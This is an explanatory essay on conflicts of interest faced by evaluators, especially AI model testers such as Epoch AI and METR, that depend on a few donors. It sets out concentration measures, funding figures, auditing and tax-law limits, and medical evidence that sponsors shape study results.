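# Managing conflicts of interest when evaluators depend on a few donors

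## What is a conflict of interest, and how can a small donor base create one?

A conflict of interest arises when someone whose judgment other people rely on stands to gain or lose from what they conclude. A doctor who prescribes a drug while owning shares in its maker has one, and so does a university running a trial of a device it has patented. The idea began in the law on trustees and others who must serve somebody else's interest, and medicine now has many rules about it. Those rules mostly deal with experts who take money from the company under review.

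Grants from foundations and rich individuals fit the rules less well. Such a donor usually has no product being evaluated, but it may own part of a company that does. In a small field, it may also pay most of the people qualified to evaluate that product. An evaluator (an outside person or organisation that assesses a product, a system or a company) can then depend on a company's owners without taking money from the company. This problem arises in outside testing of the most capable AI models. One example is the question of whether METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, is independent of people who invested in Anthropic, which develops them.

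### The standard definition

In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, set out the account that later medical policy built on. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). In a 2009 report, the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, revised this to "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment or actions regarding a primary one (chapter 2, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*). Changing "tends to" to "creates a risk" makes clear that nobody has to show that the influence occurred.

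The primary interest is whatever the expert is there to serve: the welfare of patients, valid research or, for an evaluator, accurate findings. The secondary interest is anything else the expert stands to gain or lose, such as income, promotion, fame or the chance to do a friend a favour. Most secondary interests are respectable, but they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count, which makes rules about it easier to apply fairly. The National Academies note that this focus does not mean money corrupts more than ambition does.

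Conflict-of-interest rules deal with people's circumstances because their motives and work are too hard to judge, according to Thompson (2009) in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*. People told they have a conflict often answer that they would never let it sway them, but outsiders can't see their motives, experts don't always know their own, and an inquiry thorough enough to find out would be badly intrusive. Others answer that critics should judge their work and ignore their finances, but most of the people the work affects lack the skill to judge it, and those who have the skill may not do so until the damage is done. Because the rules deal with circumstances, they sometimes restrict people who would have behaved well.

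Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson and the National Academies judge by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the money is large relative to the recipient's income or budget, when the relationship is long and close, and when the expert has wide discretion. The harm is greater when many people depend on the result and when nobody independent checks it.

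### Personal, institutional and "perceived" conflicts

An organisation can have a conflict of interest, just as a person can. *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a later chapter of the same Institute of Medicine report, says one exists whenever an institution's own finances, or those of its senior officials, put decisions about its primary interests at risk. Institutional conflicts are harder to police than individual ones. A dean or committee with nothing to gain from a researcher's consulting fees can review them, but an organisation's leaders have to judge funding on which their own success depends, and they may be reluctant to turn it away. When the Association of American Medical Colleges surveyed its members, only 38% of those that replied had a policy covering the institution's own financial interests.

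NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, uses the term "non-personal pecuniary interest" for a payment that benefits a department someone manages but doesn't go to that person, according to *Managing Conflicts of Interest in the UK National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) Clinical Guidelines Programme*. Most grants to evaluators are similar, in that nobody gets rich from them but staff salaries depend on them.

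Many policies also separate "actual" conflicts from "perceived" ones. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (Stuckler, Basu and McKee, 2011) quotes the World Health Organization's guidelines for its malaria partnership, which warn against both. Thompson and the National Academies would drop the distinction. It encourages the idea that a conflict becomes "actual" only when the expert gives in to it, but by then the problem is misconduct, which calls for different procedures. It also allows badly informed suspicion to be treated as an accusation. Suppose a journalist believes that a foundation owns shares in a company, but the foundation sold them last year. There is no conflict of interest, and the journalist's mistake only needs to be corrected. If the foundation still holds the shares, the conflict is real even if every grant it makes is impeccable.

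### The available remedies

Thompson sorts the responses into disclosure, management and prohibition. Management covers a good deal, so it helps to split it up:

- Disclosure means telling a reviewer, an employer or the public about an interest. Thompson considers it usually insufficient alone, because readers may not know what to make of the information or may have no other expert to turn to.
- Recusal means stepping aside from a decision or a piece of work because of an interest.
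- A firewall keeps a funder from influencing the choice, conduct or publication of the work it pays for. Foundations can build a similar wall indoors, between the people who invest the endowment and the people who award grants.
- Divestment means selling the asset that creates the conflict. A blind trust is a milder version, in which the owner keeps the wealth but no longer knows which companies it is in.
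- Prohibition bars the conflicted person or organisation from the activity altogether. Thompson's example is a rule that no employee of a drug's manufacturer may sit on the committee writing guidelines for that drug.

A researcher can sell shares that create a conflict of interest, but an evaluator can't sell its donor's shares or make the donor recuse itself. Several of these remedies depend on the donor, and rules for experts don't bind donors.

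### Four ways a donor can create a conflict

A hypothetical evaluator gets 60% of its $10 million annual budget from one foundation, which also holds shares in one of the AI companies whose models the evaluator tests. The company pays the evaluator nothing, and nobody on the evaluator's staff owns stock in the company.

The main funder's shares in the company create an obvious conflict. If the evaluator reports that a new model is unsafe, the company may have to delay its release, and the funder loses money if the share price then falls. Yet every member of the evaluator's staff could truthfully declare no personal holdings on a disclosure form.

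Some global health donors have had a financial stake in the areas they fund. Stuckler and colleagues examined the investments and boards of five large American foundations. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation has funded programmes to help people stop smoking, and its main stock holding, worth over $800 million, was in Johnson & Johnson, a leading maker of products for quitting. The Gates Foundation held Merck stock while it was in partnerships to test Merck products. The foundations had conflict-of-interest rules for their employees, but these did not always cover the endowment. At the Gates Foundation, Bill and Melinda Gates led the grant-making and also gave guidance to the managers of the investments.

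How much such a stake could influence a foundation depends on its size. McDonald's made up about 5% of the Gates Foundation's stock portfolio, so a bad year for McDonald's would hardly have hurt the foundation. The W. K. Kellogg Foundation held $4.1 billion of stock in Kellogg, the cereal company, against total assets of about $7.6 billion in 2008. Stuckler and colleagues acknowledge that they could trace money and board seats but could not tell whether any of these ties had changed a decision.

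Even if the hypothetical foundation sold all its shares, the evaluator would still need the foundation's $6 million next year. Losing that money would mean laying off perhaps half the staff, and the director would know this when deciding how bluntly to word a finding, even if the foundation said nothing. The National Academies measure a secondary interest against the institution's budget and consider long-term funding riskier than a one-time grant, so this would be a serious conflict under their criteria.

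Not everyone would call this a conflict of interest. Marc Rodwin, a professor of health law, argued against Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues (2018) in *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?*, a debate in the medical journal BMJ. He lists the wish to stay on good terms with possible future funders, along with career advancement and reputation, among the interests that the law does not treat as conflicts. That excludes the pressure a grant-funded evaluator is most likely to feel. But Rodwin has a point, because needing a grant does not in itself favor any particular finding. It pushes the evaluator toward whatever it believes the donor wants, so a donor who wants accurate findings, and is known to want them, may do no harm.

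An independent check would help, but it may be hard to get. Suppose the foundation also supports four of the five other groups with the skill to review the evaluator's work. Those four have no ties to the evaluator or the company, but they all have a reason not to embarrass a project that their own funder backs.

Arata Kochi, the head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained about the Gates Foundation in a memo that reached the *New York Times* in February 2008. He wrote that many leading malaria scientists had become a "cartel". Because their funding was linked, he argued, "each has a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others", and independent reviews of research proposals were getting harder to obtain (reprinted from the newspaper in First Things, *The Politicization of Science*, 2008). The foundation rejected the argument (Fierce Biotech, *Has the Gates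 Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*).

Both sides of that dispute had a stake in it. Kochi also feared that the foundation would push his own organisation out of policy making, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008). When other critics charged that the foundation made awards without independent or technical peer review, researchers on six of its malaria programmes disputed this in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They knew the process from the inside but were also grantees. The memo and the rebuttal show how hard it is to find a witness without a stake once one donor funds most of a field, though they don't establish how often reviewers held back.

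The donor may also have already made up its mind about the question under study. Kochi also complained, in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008), that the foundation pressed scientists to follow its own approach to the disease. A donor's beliefs and investments can favor the same conclusion. *Corporate practices and health* discusses Bill Gates's belief that patents drive medical innovation alongside the foundation's holdings in drug companies. Stuckler and colleagues report that the foundation sold large blocks of those holdings in 2009.

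A donor's beliefs can also conflict with its financial interests. If the invented foundation had its shares back but also held a firm public belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, it would have a financial reason to want a reassuring report and an ideological reason to want an alarming one. These may not cancel out. The evaluator's director has to guess which matters more to the person who signs the grant, and an outsider reading the report has to guess what the director concluded.

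### Do beliefs and friendships count?

People in medicine have long argued over whether a conviction counts as a conflict of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, say that it does not. They open with a smoker's lawsuit against Imperial Tobacco, in which a Scottish judge thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the unpaid scientists who had devoted their careers to the subject. To prevent that kind of reasoning, they offer three rules of thumb for identifying a conflict of interest. First, people can in theory get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but they can't get rid of their training or religion. Second, a conflict biases people in a consistent direction, as when studies favour their sponsor, while a scientist can seek glory on either side of a question. Third, the effects of a conflict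 can spread well beyond one individual.

Bero and Grundy count personal relationships, unlike beliefs, as possible conflicts of interest, because people predictably help their friends and an institution can rearrange who supervises or reviews whom. They propose handling beliefs and other non-financial influences separately from financial ties. On a panel that awards grants, members would write statements of their background and outlook, and the organisers would choose them for contrasting views. Financial ties would be handled through disclosure, checks against a payments database and recusal. Bero and Grundy worry that treating beliefs as conflicts would exclude people. They cite an analysis of US drug-advisory committees which found that every recusal for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision favouring industry, and that no expert had to step aside for supporting a product.

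The best reply comes from Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*. Their strongest point is that a desire for status can compete with a duty to be accurate just as a fee can, and that financial and non-financial interests don't differ in kind just because they need different handling. They add that the two come together, as when a drug company recruits a prominent doctor as a "key opinion leader" and offers both money and flattering recognition. They also argue that someone who declares an interest doesn't always have to withdraw. For example, members of a panel on prenatal sex selection could state their views on religion and gender and stay on the panel, which would help everyone weigh what they say.

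Wiersma and colleagues have the stronger argument about the concept, since nothing in the 2009 definition restricts secondary interests to money. But Bero and Grundy have the stronger argument about the evidence. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) found only a limited number of studies on how non-financial interests affect research, few of them replicated, and no consensus on how to define such interests. Practice is just as unsettled. NICE's categories include a clear opinion that someone has reached through research, while the disclosure form that many medical journals use has twelve items on financial interests and a single catch-all item that mentions non-financial ones.

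This dispute matters less than it might seem for an evaluator with one big donor. Bero and Grundy would put a tester's own belief that AI is dangerous in a position statement. But the donor's belief influences the tester through a grant, and dependence on that grant meets all three of Bero and Grundy's criteria: other funding could replace it, it creates pressure toward the donor's known views, and it can affect every group the donor supports.

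A donor who pressures no one but funds people who already agree is a harder case. Rodwin would leave the grantees' convictions to routine scientific debate, which he thinks corrects intellectual bias well enough because people's leanings show in what they publish. That is reasonable where the other side of the debate also has funding.

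## How can dependence on a few donors be measured and limited?

An evaluator with one donor is in a weaker position than one with ten donors who give equal amounts, and most organisations fall somewhere in between. Anyone with a list of an organisation's gifts can easily calculate where it falls, but deciding which gifts really come from the same source is harder.

### Three measures of concentration

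The simplest measure is the largest donor's share of the budget, which is how much the evaluator would lose if that donor left. For the hypothetical evaluator that gets $6 million of its $10 million budget from one foundation, the share is 60%. It would be the same whether the other 40% came from one more foundation or from thousands of small donors.

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration, takes every donor into account. It is the sum of the squares of each donor's share of the budget, with shares written as fractions. An organisation with a single donor has an index of 1, and one with many small donors has an index close to 0. The index equals the chance that two dollars picked at random from the budget came from the same donor.

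If four donors each give $1 million of the evaluator's other $4 million, the index is 0.60² + 4 × 0.10² = 0.40. If a single second donor gives all $4 million, the index rises to 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52.

An index of 0.40 is hard to interpret, but dividing one by it gives the effective number of donors, which is the number of equal donors that would produce the same index. The evaluator has 2.5 effective donors when it has one large donor and four smaller ones, and 1.9 when it has two donors.

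The effective number of donors can understate an organisation's dependence on its largest donor. Suppose one donor gives 57% of a budget and thousands of people give the rest. The index is about 0.32, which gives an effective 3.1 donors, slightly more than for an organisation with three equal donors. But if each lost its largest donor, the first organisation would lose 57% of its budget and the second only a third. The largest donor's share is therefore worth reporting alongside the effective number.

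### Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks the progress of AI and builds benchmarks, which are standard tests for models. It publishes its gifts of $70,000 or more on Epoch AI's *Funders* page. By far the largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. As of November 2026, the gifts with stated amounts add up as follows:

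| Donor | Total since June 2022 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% | 0.9136 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% | 0.0002 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% | 0.0001 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% | 0.0001 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% | under 0.0001 |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% | under 0.0001 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% | under 0.0001 |
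| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% | under 0.0001 |
| All | $50,056,707 | 100% | 0.914 |

Epoch AI therefore has eight donors in the table and an effective 1.1.

These sums leave out gifts under $70,000, a gift from Schmidt Sciences with no stated amount, and all contract income. Epoch AI names its larger clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but doesn't disclose what they paid. The missing income would have to exceed $45 million to bring Coefficient's share below half. Although this income reduces Epoch AI's dependence on Coefficient, some of it creates another conflict of interest because it comes from companies whose models Epoch AI tests, as with OpenAI's contract for the FrontierMath benchmark.

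The choice of period affects Coefficient's share fairly little. Over the twelve months to November 2026, the share was 97%. The latest grant on the list, $22.7 million in October 2026, looks like the first of three instalments, because it is a third of the $68 million over three years that Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced. Counting the whole $68 million would put the share since 2022 at about 98%.

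Other organisations' donor lists can mislead in the same way. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, said in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that the money came from "a diverse group of leading organizations", and named five. According to a copy of Coefficient's grant record on Longterm Wiki (2026), Coefficient gave FAR.AI $28.7 million over three years. If that grant is part of the total, and the total is only a little over $30 million, the other four together gave only a small part of it.

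### Which donors count as one?

The table lists Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund separately, but Tallinn, an investor and philanthropist, has financed the fund since it began in 2019. Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. Tracing money through intermediaries such as the fund identifies its ultimate source, the person, company or asset it originally came from. This hardly changes the result for Epoch AI, because Coefficient's contribution is so much larger than any other donor's.

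Counting linked donors as one source matters much more when donors look evenly balanced. If an evaluator has five donors who give 20% each, the index is 5 × 0.20² = 0.20 and the effective number of donors is five. But if three of the five hold their wealth in shares of the same AI company and are treated as one source, that source supplies 60% of the money. The index then rises to 0.60² + 2 × 0.20² = 0.44, and the effective number falls to 2.3.

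If three donors have a financial stake in the same company, an evaluator can count them separately or as one donor, depending on what it is worried about. It should count them separately if it fears that an offended donor will leave, since the other two may stay. It should count them as one if it is about to publish something damaging about the company, because all three would lose money from the same finding. It could reasonably publish both numbers.

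Merging is also crude, because donors' stakes differ in size and there's no obvious size at which a holding should count.

Pooled funds create the opposite problem. If a fund gathers money from a dozen unconnected people and one small team chooses where it goes, the recipient has a dozen donors by ultimate source, but renewal of its grant depends on that one team.

### AI safety funding as a whole

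The best overview of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), in which Manifund, itself a small funder, updates its estimates of what each major funder gives. The listed funders gave about $566 million in 2025, and $409 million of that (72%) came from Coefficient. The effective number of funders was 1.9, meaning that funding was about as concentrated as if two funders had given equal amounts.

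For 2026, Manifund expects about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient. Coefficient's share would fall to 54% and the effective number of donors would rise to 3.0, even though Coefficient would give more than twice as much as in 2025.

The 2025 figure is fairly reliable. Manifund took it from Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, which omit some grants but include a fund for global catastrophic risks that isn't only about AI. Coefficient puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $351 million, which would make its share 69%.

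The 2026 figures are less certain. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lowered its estimate for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, from $350 million in an earlier edition to $200 million in November, and raised its estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund from $30 million to $64 million. The OpenAI Foundation is the second-largest funder on the November list, at $250 million, but it had not yet published a list of its AI grants. Excluding the foundation, Coefficient's expected share is 62%.

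The OpenAI Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its arrival raises the field's effective number of donors, but an evaluator that replaced some of Coefficient's money with the foundation's would be taking money from a part-owner of a company it may have to test.

Some rows in Manifund's table overlap. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Manifund reports that he was also expected to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund. With both added, Coefficient's total rises to about 56% of the field's expected giving. Subtracting the money Coefficient receives from other donors would lower that share slightly. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that the organisation directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200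 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. But the outside money that Coefficient has described in detail went to global health, so its AI grants probably still depend overwhelmingly on the couple.

All of these percentages describe philanthropy. They leave out government research programmes and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

### What Anthropic's wealth could change

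Coefficient wants more donors in the field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* gives as one reason that some areas and organisations are ones Good Ventures "is not well-positioned to support". When it changed its name in November 2025, it also reorganised its grantmaking into funds for particular causes, which outsiders giving more than $250,000 a year can join, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.)

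Anthropic is likely to be the largest new source of funding. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). In March, Transformer had valued the same pledge at about $38 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many of its 5,300 employees own stock too, most of which they can't sell or give away until spring 2027.

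Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Global poverty and animal welfare groups hope for a share, and Anthropic has yet to settle who will choose the benefit fund's recipients, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. But even a small fraction would be large by the field's standards. Suppose the founders gave 1% of the pledged amount, $1.12 billion, to AI safety each year in seven equal parts, and everyone else gave what Manifund expects for 2026. The result depends heavily on how one counts:

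| Way of counting | Largest share | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each founder is a separate donor | Coefficient, 34% | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| Anthropic shares are a single source | Anthropic shares, 38% | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| The founders give through Coefficient, which counts as one funder | Coefficient, 71% | 0.52 | 1.9 |

So the same money could more than double the field's effective number of funders or return it to its 2025 level. If the founders gave through Coefficient, it would choose the recipients of 71% of the field's funding, and more than half of what it gave out would come from Anthropic shares.

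New donors seem likely to lean on existing advisers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on a "tiny number" of advisers to find projects. As a job advertisement, the post has reason to stress how much the job matters, but Manifund's staff estimates support the general point. Manifund estimates that 75 people work on AI safety at Coefficient, 18 at Longview and fewer everywhere else. Berger told an audience in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", KSL reported. Longview and the Astralis Foundation also advise donors or pool their money.

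The new money eases evaluators' dependence on Coefficient but also creates a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims, according to Transformer. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own. If an employee gave stock to an evaluator under that scheme, Anthropic would become a donor too, and until it sold the stock, the evaluator would own part of the company it was testing.

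### Limits that auditors and charities already use

Auditors have a similar problem, since companies pay the firms that check their accounts. The international ethics board for accountants (IESBA) sets numerical limits in its *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021). The stricter limit covers clients that are "public interest entities", such as listed companies. If one of these supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider whether having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's opinion would reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. If so, it must arrange the review. After five consecutive years above 15%, the firm must stop auditing that client.

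The firm may continue only if there is a compelling public-interest reason, a regulator or professional body agrees, and an outside accountant reviews the work each year before the opinion is issued. IESBA mentions a lack of other suitable firms as a possible reason. For clients that aren't public interest entities, the threshold is 30% for five years, and crossing it can lead to an outside review but never forces the firm to leave.

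Taken literally, none of this applies to the hypothetical evaluator, because the AI company supplies 0% of its income. The rule also doesn't cover Epoch AI's grants from Coefficient, because Coefficient isn't the company whose models Epoch AI tests.

Coefficient supplied at least 86% of Epoch AI's listed gifts in every calendar year from 2022 to 2026. If the rule applied to donors, Epoch AI would have needed outside reviews from 2023 and would now have to give up Coefficient's grants, unless it qualified for the exception. It would have a good case for the exception because few groups do similar work. The outside review might be harder to arrange, since the reviewer would also have to be independent of Coefficient.

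A 15% limit also assumes that an organisation has at least seven payers, because with fewer, at least one must exceed 15%. A large audit firm has hundreds of clients and can do without any one of them. The hypothetical evaluator with five donors can't meet the limit however it divides its budget among them.

US tax law sets a looser limit to separate public charities from private foundations. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* (2023) describes private foundations as organisations funded mainly by one source or a few. One common way to qualify as a public charity is to get at least a third of its support from government and the general public. A charity that falls short can still qualify with 10% if other facts show that it depends substantially on public support, according to the Federal Register (2008).

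The cap on each donor prevents a charity from counting a few rich donors as the general public. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, gifts from any one person, company or trust count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Anything above that still counts in the total, which makes the public fraction smaller. In 1966, when the cap was 1%, the IRS explained in a ruling that support had to come from "a wide segment of the public", not just a few individuals or families. The charity calculates its fraction over five years, and if it passes, it also qualifies for the following year, as Tax Notes explains. It can sometimes exclude an unexpectedly large "unusual grant", according to Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025).

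A charity that fails the public support test becomes a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity in some other way, and private foundations face excise taxes that public charities avoid, according to the IRS (2008). Individual donors can also deduct less for gifts to private foundations. The charity doesn't have to return any money.

The hypothetical evaluator could pass or fail depending on its smaller donors. If the other 40% comes from gifts that are each below the cap, all of it counts. Adding 2% from the main foundation brings the total to 42%, which passes comfortably. If the 40% comes from four private donors who give 10% each, each of the five donors counts for only 2%, and the total is 10%, the minimum for the fallback test. The test is a weak check on dependence because a charity with enough small donors could get nearly 69% of its money from one private foundation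 and still pass.

The tax test is also easy to get around, because the 2% cap doesn't apply to grants from government or from most other public charities, unless a donor has earmarked the money for the recipient. Based on the gifts Epoch AI lists, its public support would be about 6% if the cap applied to every donor, too low even for the fallback test. It would be 100% if Coefficient's grants had instead come from a public charity that chose Epoch AI on its own. Neither figure is Epoch AI's actual tax position, which depends on income missing from the list and on which legal entity made each grant. Epoch AI would depend equally on Coefficient in both cases. The accountants' limit is too strict for a field with few donors, and the tax test can miss the dependence altogether.

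### The cost of refusing money

Refusing a donor's money is a very inefficient way to lower that donor's share. To reduce Coefficient's share of its listed gifts to 15%, Epoch AI would have had to turn down all but $390,000 of Coefficient's $47.8 million. That would have left Epoch AI with about $2.6 million for more than four years of work, and three other donors would then each have been above 15%.

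Raising money elsewhere preserves the budget but is slow. Epoch AI would have needed another $46 million from other donors to reduce Coefficient's share to 50%, and about $269 million to reduce it to 15%. The funders on Manifund's list other than Coefficient together gave about $157 million to the whole field in 2025.

A smaller evaluator tests fewer models and has less money for skilled staff and computing power. It may also depend more on the companies it assesses, for technical help or paid contracts. Replacing a foundation's grant with an AI company's contract would raise the effective number of donors while creating the conflict that the accountants' rule addresses. The best argument against a fixed cap is that it limits only how much each donor gives, and a small payment from the wrong source can be worse than a large one from a donor with no stake in the result. METR, for instance,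 refuses gifts of any size from some donors.

There is still a case for accepting some of these drawbacks to reduce dependence on a large donor. An evaluator's report is useful only if people believe it, and they will be most skeptical when it clears a company in which the main donor has a stake. An evaluator that could survive without its largest donor can answer that suspicion better, even if the donor never leaves.

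Donors can also help limit a recipient's dependence on them. Manifund reports that Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million for its first round on condition that other funders put in another $10 million. This condition limits one donor to half of the total without requiring the recipient to turn down money, though the recipient loses the gift if nobody else contributes. Astralis, a grantmaker, limits its dependence on its own donors. It pools money from more than a dozen donors, says that none of them dominates, and takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Its grantees' money therefore comes from more varied sources, although the same small staff still chooses who receives it.

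Longer grants can also help, but only if they are binding. If a donor commits $6 million a year for three years and can't cancel, an unwelcome finding in the first year can't reduce the evaluator's funding until the grant is up for renewal. If the donor can withhold the second and third payments, the evaluator could lose $12 million, compared with $6 million under annual grants.

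## Does who pays change what researchers find?

Reducing a donor's share is expensive, so an evaluator has reason to ask whether its funding source would affect its findings. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and nearly all of that concerns companies paying for tests of their own products.

### Sponsors and favourable results

The broadest evidence is in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The 95% confidence interval for this risk ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data,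 ran from 1.17 to 1.37.

Researchers' conclusions favoured sponsors slightly more than their results did, with a risk ratio of 1.34, though Lundh and colleagues rated that evidence as low quality. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

A company can also pay researchers personally, through consulting fees or stock. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) covers a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013. The researchers searched for such payments from the drug's maker to each trial's first and last authors. Of the 132 trials where they found payments, 103 (78%) had a positive result, compared with 33 (52%) of the 63 where they found none.

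Ahn and colleagues reported this difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a positive result were 103 to 29 with ties and 33 to 30 without, a ratio of 3.23. Odds ratios look more dramatic than risk ratios, and the same figures give a risk ratio of only 1.5. Adjusted for whether a company had funded the trial, the odds ratio was 3.57, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 7.7.

Ahn and colleagues left out research grants because these go to institutions. Their result therefore applies to an evaluator's employee who owns AI stock, but not to one whose salary comes from a foundation. They also could not tell whether a neutral funder protects against the influence of personal ties. Among trials without company money, the odds ratio for authors' declared ties was 2.53, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 15.

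Other studies of personal ties have disagreed. *The ties that bind*, a commentary on the Ahn study, points out that authors with ties often run company-funded trials, which makes the influence of the ties hard to separate from that of the funding. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, which covers 178 hand surgery trials, reports no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

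Research on tobacco found a much stronger association. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 29 of those. After controlling for quality, topic, year and peer review, the paper estimated that the odds of finding no harm were 88.4 times as high for reviews by affiliated authors. If 1 in 11 unaffiliated reviews found no harm, that would mean about 9 in 10 affiliated ones did. The confidence interval is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, but even the lower end is a strong association.

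Money may not have changed the authors' minds. Tobacco companies had every reason to seek out scientists who already doubted the danger, and Barnes and Bero counted anyone who had taken industry money or joined in industry-sponsored activities as industry-affiliated. But a reader who relied on the reviews would have been misled either way. Readers could be misled in the same way if a donor funds only evaluators who already agree with it.

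Funding appears to affect results less in nutrition. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded studies reported 3.2% more positive findings than others, mostly because of research on grains.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

A company that funds trials only of its most promising drugs will get good results even if the trials are unbiased. To account for this, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors.

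The drug company Wyeth paid for fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them. It did better in one of three trials with other funding.

Her calculation is easiest to follow in placebo trials of paroxetine, another antidepressant. When paroxetine's manufacturer was involved, 47% of patients improved on the drug and 31% on the placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. Without the manufacturer, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives a sponsorship effect of 14 points.

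In Oostrom's study of 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was involved. All the trials were randomised, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which treatment. Oostrom counted a manufacturer as involved if it funded the trial, supplied the data, employed an author or appeared in an author's conflict-of-interest statement. Leaving out the conflict-of-interest statements reduced the effect only a little.

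Oostrom found an effect of 83% when comparing only company-funded trials, and 39% in drug pairs where at least one trial had no company funding. This fits the idea that the funder's stake matters, because rival companies want opposite results while a university usually has no drug to sell. The effect also tended to be larger for drugs that went on to sell more, although a good trial result could have raised sales.

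### How a sponsor can affect a study

A sponsor can influence a study at several stages without anyone falsifying data, starting with the choice of research question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study in which Fabbri and colleagues examined research funded by food companies. About 40% of the projects dealt with physical activity and only 10% with eating highly processed food. Even if all the exercise studies were accurate, the public would still learn more from this research about exercise than about highly processed food.

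The sponsor can also choose what to compare its product with. According to the same article, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Doctors can't tell from any of these comparisons whether the drug is better than a competitor's.

Even trials that compare active treatments usually favour the company that pays. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, analysed 319 such trials and found that the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high when a company had funded the trial. Many companies used a noninferiority design, which tests only whether the new treatment is not much worse than the old one, or an equivalence design, which tests whether the two are about the same. Of 57 company-funded trials with these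 designs, 55 got the result the company wanted. Such trials can be useful, for instance when a new drug is cheaper, but a company can often predict the result. Companies with rival treatments shared the cost of only three of the 182 company-funded trials.

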